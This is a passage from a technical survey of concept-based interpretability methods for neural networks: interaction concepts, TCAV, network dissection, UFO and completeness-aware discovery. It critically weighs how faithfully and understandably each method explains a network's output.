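$$\beta(S) = \frac{\max(m^+, m^-)}{m^+ + m^-}.$$

An interaction that raises the score of 17 motorbikes and lowers that of 3 gets 0.85. Li and Zhang's averages, weighted by how frequent each interaction is, were usually above 0.8. The minimum is 0.5, but rare interactions get higher values by chance. An interaction that is salient in only one sample always gets 1. If the signs were random, the average would be 0.75 for interactions salient in three samples and about 0.62 for those salient in ten. A value above 0.8 is therefore good evidence that a frequent interaction has a consistent effect, but weak evidence for a rare one.

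### Regular patterns without names

Li and Zhang also looked for networks that fail these tests. They trained small networks to predict indoor location from wifi signal strength, and gave some training examples random labels. As the share of random labels grew, a dictionary of a given size covered fewer of the interactions, and the interactions' direction became less consistent. Adding random noise to the signals had the same effects.

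These failures are informative because universal matching also holds for badly trained networks, so the tests detect something that the exact match cannot. They answer part of Li and Zhang's original doubt. The effects are always a mathematical transformation of the outputs, but in a well-trained network they show patterns that recur from input to input. *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) goes further and lists transfer between samples and consistent direction among four properties that "guarantee" a faithful explanation. Both properties were observed in particular networks, and Li and Zhang had written that they could not prove them and that a proof might not exist.

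Regularity is necessary for meaningfulness, because people can hardly name something that is different every time, but it isn't sufficient. A barcode is perfectly regular, yet shoppers can't tell from its stripes which product it stands for.

A third experiment by Li and Zhang shows the reverse, a rule that is easy to name but does badly on their measure. They recoloured pictures so that every bird was blue and every background red, and trained image classifiers to tell the two apart. The networks could do this by colour alone, and interactions among several parts of the picture made up only a small share of the total effect. Li and Zhang count this as a failure to learn visual concepts, but the rule "blue means bird" is clearly meaningful to people. It wouldn't appear in the list of interactions, because the variables there are parts such as the head, wing and tail. Readers would see an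 effect for each part and have to guess that colour mattered.

### Where the names come from

The dictionary test only makes sense if a variable refers to the same thing in every sample. Fixed image patches don't meet this condition, because the third patch from the left may show an ear in one photograph and a piece of wall in the next. The researchers therefore marked the parts by hand before computing interactions. The face parts were the forehead, left eye, right eye, nose, left cheek, right cheek, mouth, chin and hair. For the motorbikes, they started from an existing annotation of the gas tank, seat, handle, light, wheels and frame, then divided the wheels into front and back and the frame into front, middle and back.

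Human vocabulary thus enters through the choice of variables. The method then finds combinations of these named parts, which may have no names themselves. On the five motorbikes that Li and Zhang illustrate, the set {light, front wheel, mid frame} always raised the score for "motorbike". Anyone can point to the three parts, but no word covers all three, and it is hard to say why they should matter as a group. The set {handle, front wheel, front frame} is easier to describe, as roughly the front end, but it usually lowered the score. It seems odd that a complete front end would count as evidence against a motorbike.

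Such negative effects may be corrections for overlapping clues, like the −1 for two patches of blue sky. Li and Zhang gave a language model the beginning of a sentence about how diabetes affects the way "the body uses and stores", and explained its score for "glucoses" as the next word. "Diabetes" had an effect of 3.10, "body" with "stores" had 3.08, and all three together had −2.01. The −2.01 is probably a correction of this kind, since the model is unlikely to have learned a concept made of "diabetes", "body" and "stores" that lowers the score for "glucoses". There may be nothing in such a correction for a person to recognise.

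Part names can also mislead. The face network's task was to detect glasses, but none of the nine parts is called "glasses". The region labelled "left eye" presumably contains most of a lens. Someone who sees a strong interaction between "left eye" and "right eye" would probably conclude that the network responds to the eyes, when it may be responding to the frames.

Li and Zhang also tried faces without marked parts. They let an algorithm divide the pictures into patches of similar pixels, and found salient sets that they describe as "half face" and "two eyes". They judge these sets usually meaningful to humans, and say the same of word sets from a film-review classifier. Some of the word sets are easy to interpret. In "It's just not very smart", the pair "not" and "smart" lowers the score for a positive review by 0.77. But the pair "just" and "very" raises it by 0.95, which is harder to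 explain. Ren, Zhang and colleagues call a set of nose, tongue and cheek "dog-snout". In all these cases the researchers chose the names, and no outside participants checked them. In the study by Ghorbani and colleagues, participants often disagreed about names for groups of image fragments, even though those fragments looked alike.

Larger sets are likely to be even harder for people to understand. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues found that medium-sized salient interactions outnumbered small or large ones in their networks. However, interactions of one or two variables transfer best between networks. Zhang, Ren and Lou suggest that interactions in text are roughly phrases the network has learned, and add that these phrases may differ from human intuition.

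### Lawyers judge the phrases

In *Evaluating the Correctness of Inference Patterns Used by LLMs for Judgment* (2024), researchers extracted interactions from four language models that predicted judgments in legal cases, two of them specialised in law. Sixteen legal experts and volunteers sorted the phrases of each case into three groups. In a case that asks whether Andy committed assault, "chased" and "with an axe" are relevant, "morning" is irrelevant, and "with a shovel" is forbidden as a reason because it describes what another man, Bob, did.

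A fixed rule then classified an AND interaction as reliable if it contained at least one relevant phrase and no forbidden one. For an OR interaction, the rule divided the effect equally among the phrases and counted only the relevant phrases' shares as reliable. By this standard, more than half of the interactions were unreasonable or incorrect grounds for the judgment, even where the models gave the right answer.

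These interactions can still mean something to people. "The shovel counts against Andy" is useful because a lawyer can see at once that it is a bad reason. If the interactions describe the model's behaviour correctly, a list of them could reveal faults in the model even when its verdict is correct.

The figure of more than half is weaker evidence, because the rule is so strict that a set of phrases picked at random will usually fail it, and a large set almost always will. The example has four relevant phrases, two irrelevant ones and four forbidden ones. Only 14 of the 45 possible pairs are reliable, and only one of the 210 possible sets of six is. The rule also ignores whether an interaction raises or lowers the score. If "with a shovel" together with "chased" lowers the score for Andy's assault, the model may have correctly linked the shovel to Bob, but the interaction still counts as unreliable.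 The experts judged only single phrases. Nobody asked them what a combination meant, or whether they could predict the model's verdict from the list.

### Go players and the network's shapes

The most ambitious attempt to use interactions to teach people concerns Go, a board game in which AI systems have surpassed the best human players. In *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2023) wanted to extract patterns of stones from such a system so that people could learn from them. They used KataGo, a freely available program, and explained its value network, which estimates each side's chance of winning. The score they explained was the log odds that White wins.

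They let KataGo play against itself to produce board positions. In each position, they chose five white and five black stones as variables and treated all the others as a fixed background. They masked a stone by taking it off the board. An empty point naturally represents an absent stone, so the choice of baseline values is less arbitrary in Go than for a photograph.

The first results were still hard to use because most of the interactions involved many stones. Zhou, Tang and colleagues attribute this to unbalanced boards. In real games, both sides have about the same number of stones, but masking can leave White with five of the chosen stones and Black with none. The network's score levels off on such boards, and reproducing that effect requires interactions among many stones. They subtracted from the score a learned correction that depends on how many more white than black stones remain.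 This weakened the large interactions considerably. The resulting interactions explain the corrected score, so a reader who wants the network's own estimate has to add the correction back.

There were still 100 to 250 salient interactions per position, which the researchers considered too many for teaching. They looked instead for coalitions, groups of stones that appear together in many interactions, and gave each coalition $T$ the value

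$$\varphi(T) = \sum_{S \supseteq T} \frac{|T|}{|S|}\left[I_{\text{and}}(S) + I_{\text{or}}(S)\right].$$

Every interaction that contains the whole coalition adds a share of its value to the coalition's, in proportion to the coalition's size. If stones 1, 3, 8 and 9 have an interaction of 4, the coalition {1, 3, 8} receives three quarters of it, or 3. An interaction of stones 1, 3 and 4 contributes nothing, because stone 8 is missing. A few coalition values are much easier to understand than 200 interactions, but unlike the interactions, they don't add up exactly to the network's output.

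With guidance from professional players, the researchers marked 50 coalitions, and the players then interpreted the values. Many fitted the players' understanding of the game. In one position, {1, 5, 8} was worth more to White than {1, 2, 8}, and the players agreed that stone 5 protects four other white stones while stone 2 does little. Other values confused them. In another position, they couldn't explain why {6, 7, 8} had a value of 1.00 in White's favour and {3, 6, 7} a value of 1.15 in Black's. In another case, the researchers took the values to mean that a black stone was a poor move, but the players thought it was a valuable one.

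Some of the agreement rests on a doubtful comparison. When {1, 2, 3, 8} had a lower value than {2, 3, 8}, the researchers concluded that stone 1 was a low-value move, and the players agreed. The formula doesn't support this conclusion. Suppose stones 2, 3 and 8 have an interaction of 2, and stone 1 helps White by 1 without interacting with the other stones. Then {2, 3, 8} has a value of 2, but {1, 2, 3, 8} has a value of 0 because no interaction contains all four stones, so adding a useful stone has lowered the value. Comparisons between coalitions of the same size, such as {1, 5, 8} and {1, 2, 8}, avoid this particular problem.

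The study also had no outcome that would have counted against the method, because Zhou, Tang and colleagues treat patterns that fit human understanding as confirmation and patterns that conflict with it as new insights into Go. But a conflicting value could equally come from the correction for unbalanced boards, the choice of ten stones or the coalition formula. The players who judged the patterns were co-authors and had helped choose the coalitions. They didn't judge random coalitions for comparison, and nobody tested whether players who studied the patterns played better or predicted KataGo's estimates more accurately.

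No one seems to have run a controlled user study of interaction concepts to test whether people who had no part in the research can name the sets or use them to predict a network's output. The evidence that people can do so consists of examples that the researchers picked and interpreted themselves.

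## How much of the output do human-labelled concepts explain?

Methods that use interaction concepts first match the network's output and then name the concepts, if they name them at all. TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors) and network dissection instead start with a concept that someone has already named and illustrated with labelled examples, then search the network's activations for something that corresponds to it. These concepts are meaningful at least to the person who chose them, but they are not guaranteed to account for much of the output.

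### Testing one concept with TCAV

Been Kim and colleagues introduced TCAV in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. One of their questions was whether stripes matter to a network that recognises zebras. The test has six steps:

1. Collect pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures. For some concepts, 30 pictures from a search engine were enough.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations of one layer.
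3. Train a linear classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart, and take the normal of its boundary as the concept vector $v$, scaled to length 1.
4. For each picture of a zebra, compute how fast the logit for "zebra" rises as the layer's activations move a tiny step along $v$.
5. Count the zebra pictures for which the logit rises. Their share is the TCAV score.
6. Repeat with new random pictures, typically 500 times, and test whether the average score differs significantly from 0.5.

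The quantity in the fourth step is a directional derivative,

$$S(x) = \nabla h(f(x)) \cdot v,$$

where $f(x)$ is the list of the layer's activations for picture $x$, and $h$ is the part of the network that turns them into the logit. The last step is necessary because any set of pictures yields a vector, even a random one. In one layer, for example, the concept "dotted" got a high score for zebras, and the significance test filtered it out.

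By this test, red mattered for fire engines, stripes for zebras and arms for dumbbells. The concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron", although nobody had trained the network to recognise gender.

The best evidence that TCAV scores reflect what a network relies on comes from the pictures with captions, which Kim and colleagues also used to test heat maps on people. They trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, with a different rate of wrong captions for each network. Then they removed the captions and measured each network's accuracy, which should hardly drop if the network relies on the object. For cabs, all four networks relied mainly on the object, and the object also had the higher TCAV score. For cucumbers, the networks differed, and the scores followed the differences closely. But the experiment compared only two concepts, both known in advance.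 It shows that TCAV can identify which of the two matters more, but it does not show how much of the logit either one explains.

### Signs without sizes

Suppose the derivative is positive for 80 of 100 zebra pictures. The TCAV score is then 0.8, whatever the size of the derivatives. These three invented networks all get the same score:

| Network | Derivative on 80 pictures | Derivative on 20 pictures | TCAV score | Average derivative |
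|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +2 | −1 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| B | +0.001 | −0.001 | 0.8 | 0.0006 |
| C | +0.001 | −5 | 0.8 | about −1 |

Stripes matter a lot in network A and hardly at all in network B. In network C, they lower the logit for "zebra" on average. Kim and colleagues point out that the score depends only on the sign and that another measure could include the size.

Statistical significance doesn't solve this problem, because it concerns how repeatable the score is. If the score has a standard deviation of 0.1 across runs, the average of 500 runs has a standard error of about 0.0045. An average score of 0.52 would then be highly significant, even if every derivative used to compute it were tiny.

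Counting signs also makes the scores less stable than one might expect. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) reports that, for concepts such as "striped" and "zigzagged", the variance of the scores fell at first as random pictures were added. It then levelled off in many settings, even though more random pictures should give a steadier concept vector and therefore a steadier score. The proposed explanation is that a slight change in the vector can flip the sign for borderline pictures. A picture on which stripes make almost no difference can then change the score as much as one on which they make a big difference.

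A derivative also describes only a tiny step away from the actual picture. In the bedroom example from the first section, the score rises by 2 for a bed with a pillow and by 1 for a window. Suppose the network computes this as twice the product of bed and pillow, plus window, and the three concept vectors match these inputs exactly. Suppose also that 80 of 100 bedroom pictures show both a bed and a pillow, while the other 20 show neither. The derivative for "bed" is 2 if there is a pillow and 0 otherwise, so "bed" gets a TCAV score of 0.8, and so does "pillow". The derivative for "window" is always 1, so "window" gets a score of 1.0. Someone who ranks the concepts by score would put the window first, although it contributes half as much as the bed and pillow together. The three scores also don't show that a bed raises the output only when there is a pillow. If the output depended on whether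 a count was odd, a concept that always mattered could score about 0.5, because it would raise the logit as often as it lowered it.

A concept vector may also represent more than its name suggests. When Kim and colleagues used a vector learned from pictures of CEOs to sort pictures of stripes, the top three pictures showed pinstripes. They take this as evidence that the vector captures the intended concept, since CEOs often wear suits. But it also shows that the vector picks up whatever distinguishes the examples from random pictures, including the clothes.

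In the review that Kim co-wrote, Yeh and colleagues describe a hypothetical network that classifies animals by colour alone, and a collection in which 90% of the cats are white and 90% of the dogs are black. The vectors for "cat" and for colour may be so close that "cat" appears relevant, although only colour affects the output. Yeh and colleagues conclude that TCAV captures association rather than causation, and add that a user's list may contain several concepts mildly related to a prediction but omit the decisive one.

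### Putting names on single units

Network dissection gives names to the network's own units. In an image classifier, a unit is a small filter that the network applies at every position in the picture, so it produces a map of activations instead of one number. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) compared these maps with Broden, a collection of images covering 1,197 concepts. People had marked objects, parts, materials, textures and colours in the images, mostly pixel by pixel.

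For each unit, they set a threshold that its activation exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in the whole collection. They enlarged the activation map to the size of the picture and kept only the regions above the threshold. If $M$ is the set of these highlighted pixels and $L$ the set of pixels that people labelled as, say, "lamp", the score is the intersection over union,

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|M \cap L|}{|M \cup L|},$$

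with both counts added up over the images. It is 1 if the two regions coincide and 0 if they don't touch. A unit counts as a detector if its score exceeds 0.04 for some concept, and it receives the name of the concept with the highest score.

An IoU just above this cut-off can mean either a poor detector or a precise detector of something large. If the highlighted and labelled regions are equally large, they need to share only about 8% of their area to reach the cut-off. But the threshold limits each unit to highlighting 0.5% of pixels. If "sky" covers 10% of all pixels, a unit that highlights only sky has an IoU of just 0.05 and barely passes. Bau and colleagues found that a different cut-off changes how many units count as detectors but leaves the ranking of networks stable.

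They also had raters check the names by looking at 15 images for each unit, with the most strongly activating patches highlighted, and deciding whether a phrase described most of the patches. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, raters accepted a description written by a person for 194 of the 256 units. They accepted the name from network dissection for 71% of these 194, or about 138 units. In the first layer, they accepted the network dissection name for only about 21 of 96 units. Sometimes the person and the algorithm gave different names that were both defensible. For example, human annotators called one unit a "windows" detector and the algorithm called it "chequered", and these names would lead people to different guesses about how the unit responds to a picture of a chessboard.

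In another experiment, Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to the 256 activations of this layer, so that each new unit was a blend of the old ones. The rest of the network can undo the rotation, so the output stays exactly the same for every picture, but the number of distinct concepts that matched a unit fell by 80%.

This means that training aligns units with human concepts far more often than chance would, which is good news for anyone who wants to name them. It also means that two networks can compute the same function while one has five times as many nameable concepts as the other, so we can't use the number of names to measure how much of the output they explain. The number can also fall without a deliberate rotation. When Bau and colleagues added batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales activations during training, the network had far fewer nameable concepts,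 while its accuracy went from 50.0% to 50.5%.

### Removing units to see what they do

The IoU is computed from activations and labels, not the network's output, so a unit could match "snow" perfectly even if the later layers did not use it. Bau, Zhu and colleagues switched units off to find out what they contribute (*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, 2020).

The researchers used VGG-16, trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene. For this study, a computer program marked the concepts in the pictures, and the threshold let through the top 1% of activations. The 512 units of the last convolutional layer matched 51 kinds of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. A unit with a low IoU can evidently still be a fairly good detector. One unit matched airplanes with an IoU of only 0.09, although the training data had no label for them. When the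 researchers used this unit alone to pick out airliners and warplanes from another collection of photographs, its balanced accuracy was 85.6%, where guessing gives 50%.

Bau and colleagues removed units by setting their output to zero and leaving the rest of the network unchanged. They then tested how well the network could tell one kind of scene from all the others, where guessing would again give 50%. For ski resorts, the intact network reached 81.4%. Accuracy fell to 64.0% without the 4 most important units and to 53.5% without the 20 most important. The network's accuracy over all 365 classes only fell from 53.3% to 52.6%, so the damage was specific to ski resorts. When the researchers kept only those 20 units and removed the other 492, accuracy for ski resorts was still 77.7%, so 4% of the layer's units preserved 88% of the accuracy above guessing. Other classes showed the same pattern.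 Removing the 20 most important units for a class lowered its accuracy to 53.0% on average, while keeping only those 20 lowered it by just 3.6 points.

The four most important units for ski resorts matched snow, mountains, houses and trees, but the experiment does not quite establish that the network recognises a ski resort by these four things. Bau and colleagues picked the units by how much accuracy fell without them, not by their names. They ranked the units on training pictures and measured the effect on separate ones, so the units' importance is well supported. But if the "snow" unit also responds to white walls, removing it takes away both, and the loss of accuracy does not show that the name is right. The network's later layers also combined the 20 units, so a person who knows only the names has no rule for calculating a score from them.

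Units also matched concepts better when they were important to many classes than when they were important to only one or none. The available concepts may therefore describe poorly the units that distinguish a class from its closest neighbours, where accurate names might be needed most.

Bau and colleagues came closer to testing the names themselves with networks that generate pictures. In one that generates outdoor pictures of churches, removing 20 "tree" units eliminated more than half of the tree pixels and left other objects intact. Switching on 20 "door" units added doors in plausible places, such as where a window had been, but not in the sky. Both changes matched the units' names, but they involved only the presence of one kind of object, which is simpler than a classifier's decision.

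### Why the names don't add up to the output

Knowing that "striped" has a TCAV score of 0.8 and that a certain unit's activations overlap with airplane labels isn't enough to calculate the logit for a single picture. TCAV tests one concept at a time and gives no rule for combining concepts, and the overlap between activations and labels is only a correlation. Neither method comes with a surrogate model, so there is no output fidelity to measure.

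Another limit is that these methods can find only concepts that "we were already looking for", according to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025). They also need high-quality labelled data, which the paper says is only possible for precisely defined concepts. Network dissection depends on its collection of labelled images, as Bau and colleagues acknowledged in 2017. A unit that responds to something nobody labelled gets a low score and looks uninterpretable, even if people would recognise the concept. TCAV users can add any concept for which they have pictures, but they first have to think of it. In the basketball example from the first section, someone would have had to suspect the jerseys.

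There is a related method that does add up to a logit. In many classifiers, the logit for class $k$ is a weighted sum of the activations in the layer before it, with a list of weights $w_k$ and a constant. Interpretable basis decomposition (2018), which Bau co-developed, approximates these weights by a combination of concept vectors,

$$w_k = \alpha_1 c_1 + \alpha_2 c_2 + \dots + \alpha_m c_m + r,$$

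where $c_1$ to $c_m$ are the vectors for concepts such as "bed" and "lamp", and $r$ is the residual that they fail to cover. As Yeh and colleagues explain, the method allows only a few concepts per class and no negative $\alpha$, because negative weights are harder to interpret. These restrictions make the explanation easier to read, but whatever they prevent the concepts from expressing ends up in $r$, which has no name.

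### The case for an incomplete test

Kim and colleagues never claimed that TCAV was complete. They wrote that a translation from a network's activations into human concepts "need not be perfect", may miss some of what the network represents, and can't cover every human concept. On this view, TCAV is for testing an existing hypothesis. If someone wants to know whether a network uses gender to recognise aprons, a list of everything else the network uses wouldn't improve the answer.

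In Kim and colleagues' medical example, a network graded diabetic retinopathy, a disease that can cause blindness, from 0 (none) to 4 (most severe) in photographs of the retina. For grade 4, the concepts that doctors use had high scores. For grade 1, a type of aneurysm that points to a higher grade also scored fairly high, and the network often graded mild cases as moderate. The doctor who advised the researchers said she would like to tell the model to give this sign less weight for grade 1. She formed a suspicion about a specific error from an explanation that left out most of what the network computes. The researchers did not reduce the network's sensitivity to the aneurysms, so the suspicion remained untested.

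I think this defence holds when the result is positive and someone follows it up. It is weaker for negative results. A score near 0.5 for "gender" could mean that the network doesn't use gender, that gender raises the logit for half the pictures and lowers it for the rest, or that the example pictures were poor. Making sure that a network relies on nothing improper also requires knowing what it uses besides the tested concepts, which is a question about completeness.

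### What it costs to match the output with names

Ramaswamy and colleagues built UFO to measure how much fidelity an explanation loses as it becomes easier to understand. UFO explains a classifier in two stages. The first turns the classifier's activations into values for named concepts, and the second predicts the classifier's scores as a weighted sum of those values. Training balances how closely the predictions match the classifier's scores against how closely the concept values match people's labels for the pictures.

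The user decides how understandable the explanation is by choosing the form of the concept values. The easiest form to understand is a yes or no for each concept, taken from the human labels. Probabilities, such as 0.74 for "bed", are harder, and numbers of any size are the hardest. Ramaswamy and colleagues applied UFO to a network trained on the same kinds of scenes as the network Bau and colleagues had dissected. They used 19,733 photographs, started with 309 labelled concepts, and limited each explanation to 16 or 32 of them.

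They measured the average distance between the explanation's outputs and the network's, so lower is better. For a version of the network that only distinguishes indoor from outdoor scenes, the distance was 4.20 with yes-or-no labels and 0.93 with unrestricted numbers. For 16 groups of scenes, the distances were 2.95 and 1.26, and for 20 individual kinds of scene, they were 4.12 and 2.20. The readable version, which uses yes-or-no labels, was about two to four and a half times as far from the network's outputs.

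Ramaswamy and colleagues call this a trade-off between faithfulness and understandability, but the results don't consistently fit that description. For indoor and outdoor scenes, probabilities did worse than plain labels, with a distance of 6.79. When the explanation only had to match the network's top class, the order reversed for these scenes, with a distance of 7.13 for labels and 15.08 for unrestricted numbers. This reversal may not mean much, since these explanations were trained only to pick the right class, not to match the size of the scores. The distances also lack a baseline, such as the distance for an explanation that always predicts the average output, so we can use them to rank the explanations but not to tell what share of the output each one captures.

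Two things besides readability could contribute to the gap. First, the yes-or-no values come from people, while the unrestricted numbers come from the network's activations. An explanation that uses the labels therefore goes wrong when a person has labelled a pillow that the network didn't detect. Second, Ramaswamy and colleagues acknowledge that the unrestricted numbers can include information beyond the named concepts, perhaps even concepts that nobody labelled. A value called "wardrobe" might then be high for a bedroom without a wardrobe, and fidelity would improve because the value no longer matched its name.

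The chosen concepts fit this suspicion. With yes-or-no labels, the three strongest concepts for "bedroom" were bed, building (which counted against the class) and pillow. With unrestricted numbers, they were wardrobe, pitcher and flag. Across the six combinations of settings, two explanations typically shared only one or two of their ten most important concepts for a class. Part of this disagreement arises because Ramaswamy and colleagues removed overlapping concepts separately for each form of values, so the explanations weren't all built from the same list.

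### Different photographs, different explanations

UFO takes the labelled photographs as given. The same four researchers also examined the effect of changing them in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2023). They explained one scene classifier with two sets of labelled photographs, ADE20k and Pascal, both from the Broden collection.

They first fitted a simple weighted sum of concepts to the network's predictions. The top concepts for hockey arenas included grandstand, goal and ice rink with ADE20k, but were plaything and road with Pascal. Next, they used network dissection to name 123 units with each dataset. Sixty units got very different names, such as "pool table" from one dataset and "horse" from the other. The name from one dataset usually scored below the cut-off of 0.04 on the other. This makes it less likely that the names generally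 differ because units respond to both concepts, although some units may.

For TCAV, Ramaswamy and colleagues learned vectors for 32 concepts from the Pascal pictures and again from the ADE20k pictures. The two vectors for the same concept were on average about 85 degrees apart, yet both were good at recognising the concept. This is possible because many different boundaries can separate the same examples, especially in a space with hundreds of dimensions. The concept "dog" appears in 12.0% of the Pascal pictures and 0.5% of the ADE20k pictures, so the classifiers also had to separate it from different things. Since a TCAV score depends on the direction of the vector, two researchers with different photographs could reach different conclusions about the same network. Ramaswamy and colleagues compared only the vectors, so their result doesn't show how often the scores would disagree.

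They recommend using labelled images that resemble the network's training data. This advice is sensible but hard to apply, because few large image collections have concept labels.

### Concepts that are harder than the class

Explaining "bathroom" by "toilet" and "shower" suggests that the network first detects the fixtures and then infers the room. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that this requires the fixtures to be easier to learn than the room. They trained linear classifiers to recognise the Broden concepts from the activations of a standard image network, and compared their performance with the scene classifier's performance on its own classes. They measured performance by normalised average precision, which adjusts for how common each concept or class is.

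The median score was 7.6% for the concepts and 37.5% for the scenes. For a collection of bird photographs, the medians were 2.3% for concepts and 65.9% for species. For each of ten randomly chosen scenes, the top five concepts from interpretable basis decomposition included at least one that was harder to learn than the scene itself. For "bathroom", which scored 43.3%, all five were harder, ranging from "toilet" at 39.9% to "screen door" at 9.6%.

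These numbers cast doubt on the idea that the network recognises fixtures first and then infers the room, but they don't refute it. The comparison favours scenes, because the network was trained to recognise them, while the concepts were predicted by a linear classifier on top of existing activations. Using activations from a network trained on scenes made no significant difference, though such a network has not been trained on the concepts either. A network could also recognise bathrooms well from fixtures that it recognises badly, by combining weak clues. If three independent clues are each right 70% of the time, a majority vote among them is right 78% of the time. Still, the network is unlikely to rely on a concept like "screen door", at 9.6%, which is probably in the top five because of a correlation.

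### How many concepts people can use

The last part of *Overlooked Factors* tests explanations on people. Ramaswamy and colleagues recruited 125 people online, most with little knowledge of machine learning. Each saw ten photographs and said which of four scenes the network would predict. Some had explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts. They ticked the concepts they could see in the photograph, and the interface added up a score for each scene. Others saw ten example pictures for each scene instead.

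| Explanation | Median time per photograph | Concepts recognised | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 s | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 s | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 s | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example pictures | 11.6 s | – | 60.0% |

Guessing would give 25%, so all four explanations helped. But the concepts were barely better than the example pictures, which took less time. The differences were also small compared with the variation between participants (standard deviations of 22 to 30 points).

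The researchers had used only photographs for which the explanation, given the correct concepts, agreed with the network, so someone who ticked every box correctly would have scored 100%. Participants scored about 64% because the concepts they recognised in the photographs didn't always match the labels. An explanation can therefore match the network perfectly on a set of pictures and still lead people to the wrong prediction about a third of the time.

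Participants then saw how often explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 concepts agreed with the network, and chose which they preferred. Of these participants, 82% chose 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and 6% chose 64. The paper's upper limit of 32 concepts is based mainly on this result, so it reflects what people preferred more than what they were able to do. Recognition fell most between 8 and 16 concepts, correct predictions hardly changed between 8 and 32, and no participant had to work with 64.

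Network dissection shows a reader only one name per unit, and interpretable basis decomposition shows a few concepts per class. The 1,197 and 660 concepts that Ramaswamy and colleagues contrast with the limit are the vocabularies from which these methods choose. The limit applies fully to explanations that people have to add up themselves, where every concept beyond the first few takes time and adds another chance of error. Developers looking for a fault may accept a longer list than the participants did, as Ramaswamy and colleagues expect.

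## How does completeness-aware discovery try to meet all three demands?

Completeness-aware discovery, which Yeh and colleagues presented at NeurIPS in 2020, looks for concepts that are both complete and recognisable, without requiring people to name them first. Ghorbani and colleagues had earlier used TCAV to pick out the important groups of image fragments, but this could not show whether the chosen concepts were enough together. A reviewer of the paper by Yeh and colleagues thought its main advance was to express both fidelity and interpretability in a form that a computer can optimise directly.

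### From concept values back to a prediction

Yeh and colleagues cut the network in two at a chosen layer and replace the activations there with concept values:

1. The layers before the cut turn each part of the input, such as a patch of a picture or ten consecutive words, into a list of activations. The method scales this list to length 1.
2. It computes the part's value for each concept, as described in the first section. The concept vectors also have length 1, so this value is a similarity between −1 and 1.
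3. It sets similarities below a threshold β to 0, because a low value only means that the part does not resemble the concept.
4. It scales the remaining values for each part to length 1.
5. A learned map $g$ turns the values for all parts back into a full set of activations.
6. The layers after the cut, with their weights unchanged, turn these activations into a prediction.

The VGG-16 layer described in the first section has 49 patches with 512 activations each, or 25,088 numbers. Five concepts reduce these to 245 values, from which $g$ has to restore all 25,088. Each patch corresponds to a square of 164 by 164 pixels in a picture of 224 by 224, so a patch near the middle covers more than half of the picture.

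Yeh and colleagues scale the concept values for numerical stability, but this discards information. Suppose the threshold β is 0.2 and a patch has similarities of 0.9, 0.1 and −0.3 to three concepts. The two values below the threshold become 0, and scaling turns the 0.9 into 1. A patch with similarities of 0.3, 0.1 and −0.3 ends up with the same values, although it resembles the first concept much less.

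The user also has to choose which layer to take concepts from. Later layers hold more abstract concepts that cover larger areas, and Yeh and colleagues suggest starting at the layer closest to the output and moving back to one that the user "is happy with". One reviewer called this criterion "extremely subjective" but was satisfied by their reply. Another said the paper lacked an experiment comparing layers and considered the concern only partly answered.

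### The completeness score

The score compares the accuracy of the restored predictions with the network's own accuracy:

$$\eta = \frac{\sup_g P\big[\hat h(g(v(x))) = y\big] - r}{P\big[\hat h(a(x)) = y\big] - r}$$

Here $a(x)$ is the list of activations for input $x$, $v(x)$ is the list of concept values, and $y$ is the correct label. $\hat h$ is the class that the layers after the cut rank highest, and $r$ is the accuracy of random guessing. The supremum, $\sup_g$, means the score uses the best accuracy any map $g$ can achieve.

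Suppose a network with ten classes is right on 80% of inputs, guessing would be right on 10%, and the restored predictions are right on 73%. The score is then (73 − 10)/(80 − 10) = 0.9. A score of 0 means that predictions restored from the concept values are no more accurate than guessing, and a score of 1 means that they are as accurate as the network's own.

Subtracting the accuracy of guessing matters most when there are few classes. With two equally common classes, useless concepts would still give 50% accuracy, which would look respectable next to a network's 80%.

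In the coin-flip example from the first section, where the output depends on whether the number of heads is odd, the full set of concepts scores 1 and any set missing a concept scores 0. One reviewer thought this example, an XOR of all the inputs, was more pathological than typical, because part of a set usually provides part of the information. The reviewer also worried that if the score does not improve until the last concept is in place, a search algorithm that works by small improvements cannot tell which concepts to add.

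### Correct labels instead of the network's answers

The score depends on how often the restored predictions are correct, not on how often they agree with the network. In the example with accuracies of 80% and 73%, the score is 0.9 regardless of how often the two agree. The network is wrong on 20% of inputs and the restored predictions on 27%. If they are never wrong on the same input, they disagree on 47% of inputs and agree on 53%. If the restored predictions repeat all of the network's mistakes and are wrong on another 7% of inputs, the two agree on 93%.

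An explanation of a network should reproduce the network's mistakes, since people often want those explained. Reproducing them does not raise the score. The score even rises if $g$ turns one of the network's wrong answers into the right one, although the explanation then describes the network less accurately.

Feng, Moshkovitz and colleagues (2024), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations*, avoid the problem by replacing the correct label with the network's answer. They point out that to find out how an applicant's profession affects a model's loan decision, it doesn't matter whether the applicant later repaid the loan. The network's accuracy then becomes 100% by definition. The restored predictions in the example would score between 0.48 and 0.92, depending on how much their mistakes overlap with the network's.

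This matters less in practice if the network is almost always right, because its answers then nearly match the correct labels. If it is less accurate, the two sets of predictions probably still share some mistakes, because both come from the same activations and pass through the same final layers. But the score alone guarantees only the 53%, so any further overlap would have to be measured separately.

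### Any rule will do

Because the score allows any map, $g$ could work out the class by itself and then produce activations that make the remaining layers output that class. The score is therefore the best accuracy that any classifier could reach from the concept values. Yeh and colleagues say they keep the remaining layers, rather than train a new network on the concept values, because the score then takes the network's structure and weights into account and the computation is much faster. If $g$ can be any map, only the faster computation is a strong reason.

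Feng and colleagues prove what this means in the simplest case. For a single concept that is either present or absent, and a network that answers yes or no, the best achievable agreement is

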